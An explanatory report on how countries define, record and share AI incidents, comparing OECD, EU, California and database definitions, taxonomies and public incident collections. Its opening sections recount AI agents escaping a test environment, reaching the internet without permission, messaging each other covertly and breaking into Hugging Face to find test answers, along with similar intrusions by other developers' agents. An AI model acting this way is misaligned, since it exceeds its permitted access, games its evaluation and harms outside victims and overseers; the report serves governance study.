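# International AI institutions and the sharing of AI incidents between countries

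## Why countries want to share information about AI failures

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an artificial intelligence system leads to harm. Companies, researchers and volunteers keep records of these incidents, and some laws now require the largest AI developers to report the most serious ones to a public authority. Most reports go no further than the company or one government. But AI systems work across borders, so diplomats, regulators and researchers are trying to work out how countries could share what they know about AI failures, and whether an international body should run or oversee the exchange. Much of the debate in late 2026 centers on a case from that summer, in which AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser, got out of a test at one American company and broke into the servers of another.

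### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a website where developers store and share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it told its users that an intruder had entered part of its production systems, reached some internal datasets and obtained several credentials (the passwords and keys to its services). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole operation to autonomous AI agents, which had left a log of more than 17,000 events. The company had detected the intrusion itself, shut it down and reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know whose AI was responsible.

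Five days later OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced that the agents were its own. Its staff had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure how well several models could attack computer systems. According to OpenAI (2026), the models got out of the closed test environment and onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test, though nobody had told them to do either.

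The breach of Hugging Face took place on 10–12 July 2026, after two months of earlier agent activity inside OpenAI. The companies date the hack to July, while Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a reprint of a UN News story, places it between May and July because it counts from the earlier activity. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left the first message for other agents inside OpenAI's own network on 12 May, and an agent reached the internet without permission on 26 May. On 10 July an agent obtained working credentials for Hugging Face, and by 12 July the agents controlled servers there.

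On 16 July, the day Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether it had affected OpenAI. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a blog post based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, describes what happened next. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found in an internal investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them. OpenAI realised only then that the attack had come from OpenAI itself.

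By that time Hugging Face had reported the attack to the FBI, according to Fortune (2026). Officials at the European Commission, the EU's executive, told reporters that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, which had had similar trouble, both informed them before going public (Foo, 2026, for Reuters). OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and published on 21 July, so the Commission can have had at most a day or two of notice from OpenAI. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) reported that a White House official confirmed on 23 July that Michael Kratsios, the president's top technology adviser, had been briefed. The same day, The National (2026) still could not establish whether the federal agencies in charge of cybersecurity had received any notice.

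Little of this information came through purpose-built reporting systems. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from an AI governance think tank, notes that the public learned of the year's incidents only from independent researchers, the firms involved, victims and government evaluators. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws at the time.

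A hazard is a condition or event involving AI that could plausibly lead to an incident. OpenAI had one by late May, weeks before the Hugging Face breach, when an internal team noticed that agents were reaching the internet from environments that were supposed to have no access to it. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, through luck or a safeguard. One occurred on 4 July, when the agents' activity overloaded and knocked out a piece of OpenAI's internal software. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the software, and Hugging Face was still untouched. According to OpenAI, the people who led that response did not know what the other team had seen in May. On 8 July the agents were back on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act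 on.

These lines are less firm than they look. In October 2026 three US agencies published guidance on what they call a "super intelligence control incident". Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the term covers cases where an agent takes significant uninstructed actions and so compromises the controls around it, whether or not anyone outside the developer is harmed. By that definition, the unauthorised internet access in May was probably already an incident, not just a hazard.

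A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The model that drove most of the breach was a frontier model, but it was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A foreign regulator that watched only the products on its own market would have had no reason to know it existed.

### Why one country's records are not enough

For four days in July, Hugging Face had a log of an attack but did not know who the attacker was, while OpenAI had the attacker in its own network but did not know that Hugging Face was the victim. The match came about almost by accident, even though both companies have their headquarters in the United States and were already in contact. If the developer, the servers, the victim and the responsible regulator are in four different countries, none of those countries may be able to tell what happened from its own records,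 even if they are excellent.

Cases of roughly this kind have already occurred. OpenAI's agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months, writing about 18,000 posts and passing messages to one another through the site. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* dates the episode to the spring of 2026, but OpenAI confirmed it only on 5 September, after outside researchers had found it. Two days later, a Commission spokesperson said that an incident report had arrived, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Australia received worse notice of another incident. After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurer, it waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox,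 according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026).

Even a powerful regulator can lack basic facts about an AI failure. In October the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about the summer's breaches. According to people familiar with the matter, it asked, among other things, whether the agents had hit any organisation based in the EU. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the answers on 6 December.

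A second reason is that companies offer the same AI model in many countries at once, so a fault that one regulator finds is present in every other country where the model is used. Most governments have no laboratory that could find the fault independently and depend on others to tell them. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the General Assembly created in 2025, studied the breach and warned in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a local failure could spread across national boundaries. It also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security as well as of corporate governance.

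Sharing records helps countries spot patterns in rare failures. To use invented figures, suppose a failure occurs independently in each of twenty countries, on average once every two years. In any given year, a single country has about a 9 per cent chance of seeing it at least twice, the minimum needed to suspect a pattern. If the countries pool their records, they can expect ten cases a year, and the chance of seeing fewer than two is about one in two thousand. Real failures will often not be independent, since a faulty update could strike everywhere in the same week. That strengthens the case for pooling, because each regulator would see only one strange event and might dismiss it as a one-off.

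In 2026, agents from three different developers intruded on outsiders. The incidents at the German wiki, the Australian portal and Hugging Face involved OpenAI's agents. Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations during tests, and Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory. Seen together, these cases are hard to dismiss as one firm's bad luck. Near misses provide further cases, and in Hoefer's words they "can help show what nearly fails repeatedly".

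Not everyone accepts that the breach justifies new international institutions. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objects that the UN Scientific Panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery about AI and set aside the familiar remedy of corporate liability. The objection has some force for the July breach, because the warning signs were inside one company and its teams didn't need a treaty to share them. But corporate liability also depends on information about incidents. An Australian or German court cannot hold a developer liable for an intrusion that nobody has traced to it, and in the German case outside researchers did the tracing. A more awkward problem is that a candid report sets out exactly what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, which plaintiffs, prosecutors and hostile governments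 would also like to have.

### The steps of an incident system

A working system has to do seven things, in roughly this order:

1. Define: governments and companies agree which events count and use the same words for them.
2. Record: someone writes each event down in a form that others can search and compare, and preserves the evidence.
3. Report: the developer, or whoever else finds the failure, tells a public authority within a set time.
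4. Escalate: that authority passes a serious case to a higher body, national or international.
5. Warn: those who hold the information alert other countries that use the same system or face the same threat.
6. Investigate: people with access to the evidence, preferably independent of the developer, establish what happened and why.
7. Learn: developers and regulators change what they do, and someone checks that they have.

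When an early step in the chain is weak, the later steps get less information. Californian officials concluded that the Hugging Face breach fell below their state's threshold for mandatory reports, so California did not require one. At a later step, OpenAI brought in outside investigators voluntarily. GovAI makes seven recommendations for closing such gaps, including mandatory reports of near misses, rules on which data developers must preserve, and independent investigation of serious cases. The recommendations address almost every step in the list, but none deals with passing a case to another country or warning it. That is understandable in a brief about the laws of American states and the EU, but it does show that these steps have received the least thought.

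Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN Scientific Panel, points to aviation, medicine and cybersecurity as industries that learned to manage high-risk systems through incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards. But Lu doubts that the same practices will be enough once AI agents become more autonomous and harder to monitor.

### What an international body could do

People who call for an international AI agency may have any of five jobs in mind. The mildest is to assess evidence, with experts summarizing what is known about AI's risks for governments without telling them what to do. Another is to set standards, such as common definitions and report forms. Costa Rica proposed a modest version of this at the first Global Dialogue, the UN's new yearly meeting on AI governance. According to a UN transcript, its delegate asked for shared terminology and "interoperable incident reporting"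 before the 2027 session. Interoperable means that one country's system can read reports from another's.

Verification is much more intrusive, because outsiders need access to documents, models or data centres to check that a state or company is keeping to an agreement. The EU's AI Office, for example, can demand documentation from developers that serve the European market, evaluate their models and ask for access to them. The Next Web put the size of the unit that uses these powers at 36 people. An international body could also coordinate governments during an emergency, such as when AI agents are active on servers in several countries at once. It could give countries without their own AI companies the expertise, computing power and information they need to use and assess AI.

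The jobs call for different powers, and they can get in each other's way. A scientific panel needs independence from governments, while an emergency body needs their ministers on the telephone. A company will tell an adviser about a near miss more readily than it will tell an inspector who can fine it. In December 2026 the work is scattered among bodies and channels with quite different origins:

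| Body or channel | Date | One function |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Online since November 2020 | Collects public reports of AI incidents in searchable form |
| AI Incidents Monitor of the OECD, a club of mostly wealthy countries | Online since November 2023 | Tracks AI incidents in the world's news |
| UN Scientific Panel | Exists since August 2025 | Assesses evidence for governments |
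| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Makes frontier developers report critical safety incidents to the state |
| Global Dialogue | First met in Geneva, July 2026 | Brings governments together once a year |
| EU AI Office | Enforcement powers since August 2026 | Receives reports of serious incidents from developers of the most powerful models |
| US federal channel (three security and standards agencies) | Guidance of October 2026 | Takes voluntary reports of control incidents and near misses |

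None of the seven exists to carry a warning from one government to the rest of the world.

### Two meanings of fairness

People who work on these institutions use the word "fairness" in two senses. The first is about how AI systems treat people. A recruitment tool that ranks women below equally qualified men is unfair in this sense, and so is a welfare system that wrongly flags one ethnic group for fraud more often than others. The second is about whether countries have a say in the rules for AI, hear about failures in time, and have the means to act on what they hear. UN News (2026) refers to the second sense when it lists the investment in infrastructure, expertise and institutions that countries need to govern AI "on their own terms".

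A government with a seat on every committee may still run a discriminatory welfare system at home, and giving more governments a seat does not by itself help the people whom that system flags. Unequal treatment of people and unequal influence among governments can also occur together. If a model works badly in a language spoken mainly in poorer countries, people who use it in that language get worse treatment, and their governments often have the least leverage over the developer.

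Unfair treatment of people also fits the seven steps less well than a breach does. The events at Hugging Face had a date, a victim and a log. Harm from a hiring tool that turns away some applicants slightly too often may have none of these, because each applicant can see only their own rejection. This kind of harm is ongoing and spread over many people, with no single event to report, so whether an incident system records it depends on how the system defines an incident.

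## Deciding what counts as an AI incident

Governments, legislators and volunteer archivists have each written their own definition of an AI incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reported no consensus on the term as of July 2025. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) found that the main definitions still differed on whether anyone has to be harmed for an event to count as an incident.

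Five definitions of an AI incident illustrate the different purposes such definitions serve. The OECD wrote one as a common definition for governments. Two belong to public archives, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository. The other two determine what must be reported by law. Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act, the bloc's main law on AI, defines a "serious incident", and California's SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" for developers of frontier models. Legislators have reason to draft more narrowly than archives do, because a loose legal definition can put companies in breach for not reporting things they didn't know they had to report, while a loose definition in an archive leads to some irrelevant records.

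### The definitions compared

The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an event or series of events that causes actual harm, and counts near misses only as hazards. The EU definition also requires harm. The AI Incident Database accepts near harm as well as harm. It also accepts allegations of either, because its editors work from public reports and do not judge whether they are true. AIAAIC's definition covers an event that "causes or potentially causes harm", but only if the event is sudden and becomes public.

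California's definition has four clauses, and three of them require harm. One covers death or bodily injury that results when someone steals, alters or gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. A second covers death or bodily injury from loss of control of a model, and a third covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The fourth applies when a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

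Researchers quote the clause on model weights differently. Sidhu and colleagues give the outcomes as death or bodily injury, while Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, add property damage. Gomez and colleagues cite section 1107, which is in the law's whistleblower chapter rather than the part that contains the duty to report, so the papers may be quoting different passages. Including property damage would matter if someone stole a model's weights and used them to wreck a company's servers without injuring anyone.

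The lists of harms overlap a good deal, except for California's. The OECD's covers health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities and the environment. Perset and Aranda read these broadly, counting psychological harm under health, damage to a person's reputation under rights, and financial loss under property. The EU's list is similar but leaves out communities. The AI Incident Database adds harm to institutions and politics. AIAAIC's definition names no kinds of harm, but *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) lists nine for use with AIAAIC's repository, from physical injury to loss of autonomy. All of these lists cover discrimination, but California's SB 53 has no clause for it.

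The EU text requires different levels of severity for different kinds of harm. Harm to health, property or the environment must be serious, and a disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. But the clause on fundamental rights has no such qualifier, so any breach of an EU obligation that protects those rights appears to be enough. The OECD's separate definition of a *serious* AI incident, which Perset and Aranda aligned with the EU draft, does require a rights violation to be serious. A single unlawful rejection by a hiring tool could therefore be a serious incident under the EU text and an ordinary one under the OECD's definitions. Gomez and colleagues doubt that developers can apply the EU's rights clause at all, because someone would first have to list every relevant obligation, decide what breaches it, and find signs of a breach in data that the developer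 holds.

California's catastrophic threshold is far higher, at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Gomez and colleagues. The AI Incident Database has no such minimum, but its editors exclude what *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) calls "ordinary friction". For example, thousands of complaints that a chatbot is offline do not count as an incident unless the outage had a serious effect, such as interrupting emergency care.

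Definitions also differ in how closely the AI has to be tied to the harm. Under Atherton and McGregor's "but-for" test, a harm doesn't count if it would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system, but the system need not be the main cause. The OECD and EU definitions both accept an indirect link, but the OECD counts harm from developing or using a system, whereas the EU text refers to an "incident or malfunctioning". A biased hiring tool may work exactly as its maker built it, in which case its coverage under the EU definition would depend on the word "incident", which the Act does not define separately. AIAAIC's definition doesn't mention AI, which fits the repository's wider interest in algorithms and automation. California's definition is the strictest, since most of its clauses specify how the harm has to come about.

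The but-for test works well for a car crash but badly for a person whose mental health declines over months of conversation with a chatbot. Gomez and colleagues found that nobody can tell, for any single exchange, whether the harm would have happened without it.

### Two invented cases

Suppose a company uses an AI tool to screen job applicants for a year, and the tool rejects qualified women it would have accepted if they had been men. In a hospital, another AI tool recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug, but a nurse notices the error before giving the drug. Newspapers report both.

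| Definition | Hiring tool | Hospital tool |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Incident: a series of events that violates rights | Hazard: it could plausibly have led to injury |
| AI Incident Database | Incident if reports trace decisions about an identifiable group; otherwise an "issue" | Probably an incident: near harm that a person prevented |
| AIAAIC repository | Unclear: the harm is real, but a year of rejections is not sudden | Unclear: potential harm counts, but the event must amount to a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis |
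| EU AI Act | Probably a serious incident: EU law bans sex discrimination in hiring | Not a serious incident: nobody came to harm |
| California's SB 53 | Not a critical safety incident: no injury, catastrophe or deception of the developer | Not a critical safety incident: nobody came to harm |

Under SB 53, the hospital case would probably not count as an incident even if the patient had died, because bad advice is not a loss of developer control and the tool might not run on a frontier model.

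Whether the case belongs in the AI Incident Database depends on the nurse's job. Atherton and McGregor count an event as near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the injury. In their examples, a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, while a robot that detects the fault and shuts itself down usually does not. But they say an AI system can include human operators and workflows. If the hospital introduced the tool on condition that a nurse checks every dose, an editor could reasonably decide that the nurse was part of the system and leave the case out.

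### The dispute over near misses

The patient in the invented case survived because the nurse checked, but that did not make the tool any less dangerous. Other hospitals may be using it with less careful staff. The main argument for recording near misses is that they expose a fault while it is still easy to fix.

Developers also often cannot tell whether the use of their model led to harm. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a model that helps someone with a chemical or biological weapon. The developer can see the conversation, but not what the person does next. If developers must report only confirmed harm, they may never have to report the conversation, or may report it too late. Gomez and colleagues also describe a platform for AI agents that left a database exposed. The actual harm scored 2 to 3 on a five-point scale, but it could have scored 4 or 5 if an attacker had exploited the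 weakness.

The case against requiring reports of near misses is mostly about volume. Suppose 2,000 hospitals use an AI dosing tool, and staff at each overrule a dangerous recommendation once a week. A duty to report every near miss would produce 104,000 reports a year from one product, nearly all describing the same problem. Sidhu and colleagues note that a wider duty burdens both the companies and the authorities that receive the reports, particularly if officials have to read each one. A count of near misses can also make a careful hospital look worse than one that doesn't notice its mistakes.

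Near misses are hard to find in public sources. An early set of labels on the AI Incident Database classified 41 incidents as "harm caused", 15 as "near miss" and 44 as "unclear/unknown".

Positions differ widely on what the law should require. Sidhu and colleagues contrast the EU's approach, which requires reports only of serious incidents, with Dixon and Frase's proposal to require reports of all incidents and near misses, whatever their severity. Gomez and colleagues take a position in between. They would act before harm is confirmed when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the risk and the harm it leads to. They read the deception clause in SB 53 as the only part of that law that already applies without confirmed harm. The volume of reports is a strong argument against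 requiring companies to report every near miss, but not against requiring them to report a short list of dangerous ones.

Even organisations that agree near misses are worth recording classify them differently. The OECD counts a near miss as a hazard, while the AI Incident Database counts it as an incident. The database has a separate category, "issues", for dangers that have not yet produced an event. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan to harmonise issues with the OECD's hazards, but renaming the category alone would still leave near misses classified differently. Anyone who merges the two sets of records has to reclassify the near misses by hand.

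### One incident or ten thousand?

Suppose a faulty update reaches ten thousand deployments of one model, and each gives somebody harmful advice. The engineer who has to repair it would count one fault, while the people seeking compensation would count ten thousand injuries. Cybersecurity has a partial answer in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, which gives each known software flaw a single shared identifier. An AI incident database could do the same for the fault and record the number of victims separately.

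In the AI Incident Database, a variant is a distinct event that involves the same system as a known incident and has similar causes and harm. Atherton and McGregor also let editors record a campaign, such as a disinformation operation, as one incident and create a separate record for a particular episode within it. They warn against creating a record for every post or target.

Whether a law treats related events as one incident or several can determine whether it covers them at all. If a frontier model contributed to one death in each of sixty hospitals, the deaths together would exceed the threshold of 50 in California's SB 53, but each counted separately would fall far below it. Gomez and colleagues point out that SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no rule for adding related cases together. Perset and Aranda, however, included a "series of events" in the OECD's definition partly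 so that small incidents could add up to a serious one.

An AI incident's score can depend on whether harmful outputs are counted separately or together. At its peak, the chatbot Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. On the scale that Gomez and colleagues use, one such image might score 2 or 3 out of 5, while the whole pattern scores 4 or 5.

It can be just as hard to say when an incident starts and ends. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues could not establish exactly when the problematic parts of the algorithm came into use. The end date is not obvious either, since many children went into foster care and the families' debts outlasted the accusations. The European Commission's reporting template includes a field for an end date, but Sidhu and colleagues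 note that it does not define one. It could mean the day the developer fixed the system, the harm stopped, or someone put the harm right, and these could be years apart for the women whom the hiring tool rejected.

Atherton and McGregor avoid part of the problem by asking editors for one main date, normally that of the event or the earliest known harm. A single date is enough to find a record but not to measure how long the harm lasted. The two dates given for the Hugging Face breach reflect the same difficulty.

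Harms that don't come from a single event, such as a recommendation system slightly worsening inequality across a whole population, are even harder to count. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues wrote that the AI Incident Database indexed such harms to society. Under the stricter October 2026 guide, a study that finds a statistical disparity but no identifiable cases is recorded as an issue. This keeps the incident records cleaner but excludes some of the best evidence of discrimination. Gomez and colleagues call continuing harms of this kind "standing conditions" and suggest watching for abnormal changes in their rate instead of waiting for an incident.

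### Sorting incidents by cause and by harm

Once an event is in a database, a taxonomy makes it comparable with others. The main taxonomies sort incidents either by what went wrong or by who or what was harmed.

Goals, Methods and Failures is a taxonomy of causes that records what the system was for, which technology it used and which technical failure led to the harm. Each label is marked as known or potential, which is useful when the evidence is a newspaper article. The causal taxonomy from MIT's AI Risk Repository is simpler. It records which entity caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional and when in the system's life it arose.

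Many researchers classify harms using the framework in *Adding structure to AI Harm*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It separates tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has happened from harm that may yet happen. MIT's domain taxonomy sorts cases into seven broad areas and 24 narrower ones.

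The hiring tool would get a different label under each taxonomy. Under Goals, Methods and Failures, its goal might be ranking applicants and its failure might be skewed training data. In MIT's causal taxonomy, it would probably be an unintentional harm caused by an AI system after release, and in MIT's domain taxonomy it would come under discrimination. Under CSET's framework, it is a violation of rights, and also a financial loss if the women can show lost pay. All of these labels can be correct at once. An engineer looking for similar faults needs the technical label, while an equality regulator needs the one for discrimination.

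Legal definitions can't coexist so easily, because they determine who has to do what. Two researchers who label the hiring tool differently can both keep their labels, but a company that operates under two laws with different definitions of an incident has to assess every event twice and may have to report it under only one of them. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that legislators must eventually reconcile their definitions, whereas a database can make good use of several taxonomies. New York has already moved in this direction with its RAISE Act, the final version of which adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. An earlier version required death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or a billion dollars in damage.

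Having many taxonomies still has drawbacks. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) argues that incident databases differ so much in structure and detail that they are less useful than they should be. Labelling also takes work. In 2024, the AI Incident Database held more than 750 incidents, but editors had applied the CSET taxonomy to only 214 of them and the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy to 188. MIT now runs a tracker that uses a language model to read the database's reports, suggest causes and rate the severity of each incident across ten kinds of harm.

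### Open problems

Sidhu and colleagues list three open problems for definitions. Two came up in the disputes above: whether unrealised harm should count, and how to count repeated, spread-out or continuing harm. The third is how to tell whether a definition is any good. Gomez and colleagues offer one method, which is to apply a set of criteria to documented cases and see which ones they miss. They tried this on ten incidents and found that their own severity scale had no good way to measure distress or loss of dignity. Neither the deepfakes nor psychological harm from chatbots reached level 4 in any single category, even though regulators had clearly treated both as severe.

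Ideally, a taxonomy would place every incident in exactly one category, but categories broad enough to guarantee this may tell the reader very little. Abercrombie and colleagues let their categories overlap, so an incident can appear under both personal health and public health. This is more informative, but the category totals no longer add up to the number of incidents.

Technology also changes faster than the categories. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a taxonomy of AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most incidents would now fall under "other". Updating the taxonomy would solve this, but figures from before and after the update would not be comparable unless someone relabelled the old records.

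The last problem is whether researchers can reuse taxonomies of AI *risks* to sort incidents, as MIT does. A list of risks has to include disasters that have never happened, so some of its categories may stay empty for years. Another category may have to hold thousands of everyday failures that its designers had no reason to tell apart.

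## Collecting and recording incidents in public databases

No one is required to report incidents to public databases. The databases draw mostly on news stories, which editors or software turn into records that others can search and compare. Researchers rely mainly on the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), the AIAAIC repository and the MIT AI Incident Tracker.

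### From a news story to a record

In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that an AI tool for transcribing medical appointments had added a false claim of drug use to a patient's notes. By mid-September the AI Incident Database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, listed the case as incident 1695.

Atherton and McGregor describe how a submitted article becomes part of an incident record. Someone submits the article with its author, date and full text. An editor checks that there was a specific event, that an AI system helped to cause it, that somebody suffered harm or nearly did, and that at least one source supports the account. If the database already has the event, the editor attaches the article to the existing record. An article about a later lawsuit over the Australian notes, for example, would go into the record that already covers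 them. If the event is new, the editor writes a title and a paragraph of about 500 characters, chooses a date, and names the alleged developer, deployer and victims.

Editors write the records in English, but the sources can be in other languages. A record from September 2026 about a knife attack in Zurich, which the attacker reportedly planned with ChatGPT, cites a Swiss article in German. Records can also appear long after the incident. The Zurich attack took place in October 2024, and another record on the front page at the time, about a police lieutenant in Kansas who tracked his estranged wife with a licence-plate reader, cites a story from 2022.

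AIM uses software to collect and record incidents. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it gets its news from Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day concern AI. A small language model discards the ones that look irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

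The larger model then labels each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. For example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are labelled hazards. Another model adds details such as the country, industry and type of harm. Finally, the software compares the event with the ten most similar ones already recorded and uses a model to determine whether to merge them. The OECD gives two different figures for the number of incidents and hazards this process identifies, about 10 a day and about 30 a day.

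AIM collects articles about an event for only four days. The OECD warns that anything published later is likely to appear as a separate event. If the Australian patient sued a year later, AIM would probably show two incidents where the AI Incident Database shows one.

The AIAAIC repository began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes it as now open to all and independent of government and industry. Its public form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, promises confidentiality and says that the repository's staff review every submission. They accept controversies as well as incidents, and are particularly interested in cases where secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash. A government that refuses to explain its welfare algorithm might therefore get an entry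 even if no one has shown that the algorithm harmed a claimant.

The MIT tracker only adds labels to the AI Incident Database's records, so it also lacks any event that the database's editors missed.

| Collection | How events get in | Size | Money and backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | People submit reports and editors review them | About 1,600 incidents | Grants and donations; now seeking sponsors |
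| AIM | Software scans the world's news | 7,027 entries | The OECD, with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation |
| AIAAIC repository | People submit cases and staff review them | 1,478 entries | Independent of government and industry |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | A language model labels the AI Incident Database's records | About 1,600 incidents | Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative paid for one researcher's work |

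The figure of 1,600 comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. The figures for AIM and AIAAIC count the entries that *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) analysed. Adding the sizes would not give a worldwide total, because the same event can appear in several collections.

The AI Incident Database has little money for something so widely used. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, recommended a grant of $100,000 for its upkeep. In *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026), one of the database's leaders, reports over 400,000 active users in 2025 and a jump in hosting costs that December. McGregor hopes companies that sell governance and compliance services will become long-term sponsors in exchange for early access to the data and direct input into the database's development. Their sponsorship may keep the site running, but some of their customers could be firms whose failures the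 database's editors write up.

### What a record should contain

The OECD has written a common template so that records from different countries can be compared. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) began with 88 possible criteria from four existing schemes, including the AI Incident Database and an OECD portal for product recalls. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the schemes and added 19 others, for a total of 29.

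Only seven of the 29 are mandatory:

- a title
- a description
- how the AI system relates to the incident
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- the type of harm

Under the standard, the date, the country, the name of the system and the organisation behind it are all optional. A report on the Hugging Face breach could therefore comply without mentioning July, the United States or OpenAI.

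The framework requires few fields because it is meant to let anyone report, and people often don't know which company made the system that harmed them. Even Hugging Face could not have named the developer on 16 July. But a regulator in another country needs the optional fields to find out whether the same system is in use there. Perset and colleagues let authorities make more criteria mandatory, and the obvious step is to require the system's name and version from developers while leaving them optional for the public.

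Dixon and Frase (2025) wrote the template in *AI Incidents* for companies with a legal duty to report, but they also want it to guide voluntary and citizen reports. As Sidhu and colleagues summarise it, the standard parts are the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the surrounding context. This template and the OECD's agree on harm and severity but differ most on technical data, which the OECD leaves optional. Technical data is easier to provide for a company with access to its own logs than for someone like a rejected job applicant.

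The OECD plans to test its framework by opening AIM to public submissions, and is still developing the process.

### What the counts cannot show

It is tempting to use these databases to rank countries or companies by how dangerous their AI is. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain why that fails. A raw count mixes three things: how much people use AI systems, how often that use leads to harm, and how likely a harm is to be noticed and reported. Roughly,

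recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded.

Suppose that country A has 200 incidents in a year and country B has 100. A has a tenth of B's press coverage, and only 5 per cent of its incidents reach a database, compared with 50 per cent of B's. The database then shows 10 incidents for A and 50 for B, so B appears five times as dangerous even though A had twice as many incidents.

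Now suppose that 40 million people use AI in A and 10 million in B. The true rate is then 5 incidents per million users in A and 10 in B, so a person who uses AI is at greater risk in B. The database correctly ranks B as worse on this measure, but it exaggerates the twofold difference to twentyfold, because it has recorded only 0.25 incidents per million users in A and 5 in B.

Someone who knew that A's records captured 5 per cent of its incidents could divide the 10 recorded incidents by 0.05 to get the actual total of 200. But nobody knows that percentage, because working it out would require counting the incidents that nobody reported.

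Trends within one country are more reliable than comparisons between countries. If a database consistently records 5 per cent of a country's incidents and its records for that country rise from 10 to 20, incidents there have probably doubled. But the records would also double if the number of incidents stayed the same and a scandal led journalists to report twice as many of them. Changes to a database's methods can also create apparent trends. AIM switched to language models in November 2024, and the OECD has been relabelling its older records to match.

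Dividing the number of incidents by the total volume of AI news partly corrects for growth in coverage. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a talk on the OECD's data, found that the number of reported incidents was rising while their share of all AI-related events stayed stable. On AIM's website, the OECD says that the share has fallen. Either result gives some reason not to treat more news as more harm. But the share still depends on media attention and doesn't measure how much AI is used. If newspapers doubled their coverage of AI companies' share prices, the incident share would fall without any reduction in harm.

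Mengesha and colleagues prefer to estimate harm and use separately for one narrow question at a time, and to give no answer when the plausible range is too wide. They tried this on conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Matching records in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold, from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025, but the number of cases they covered rose from two to somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the 12 records were about individuals and three were about safety tests, so most of that range presumably comes from the other three, which were composites. One of those drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

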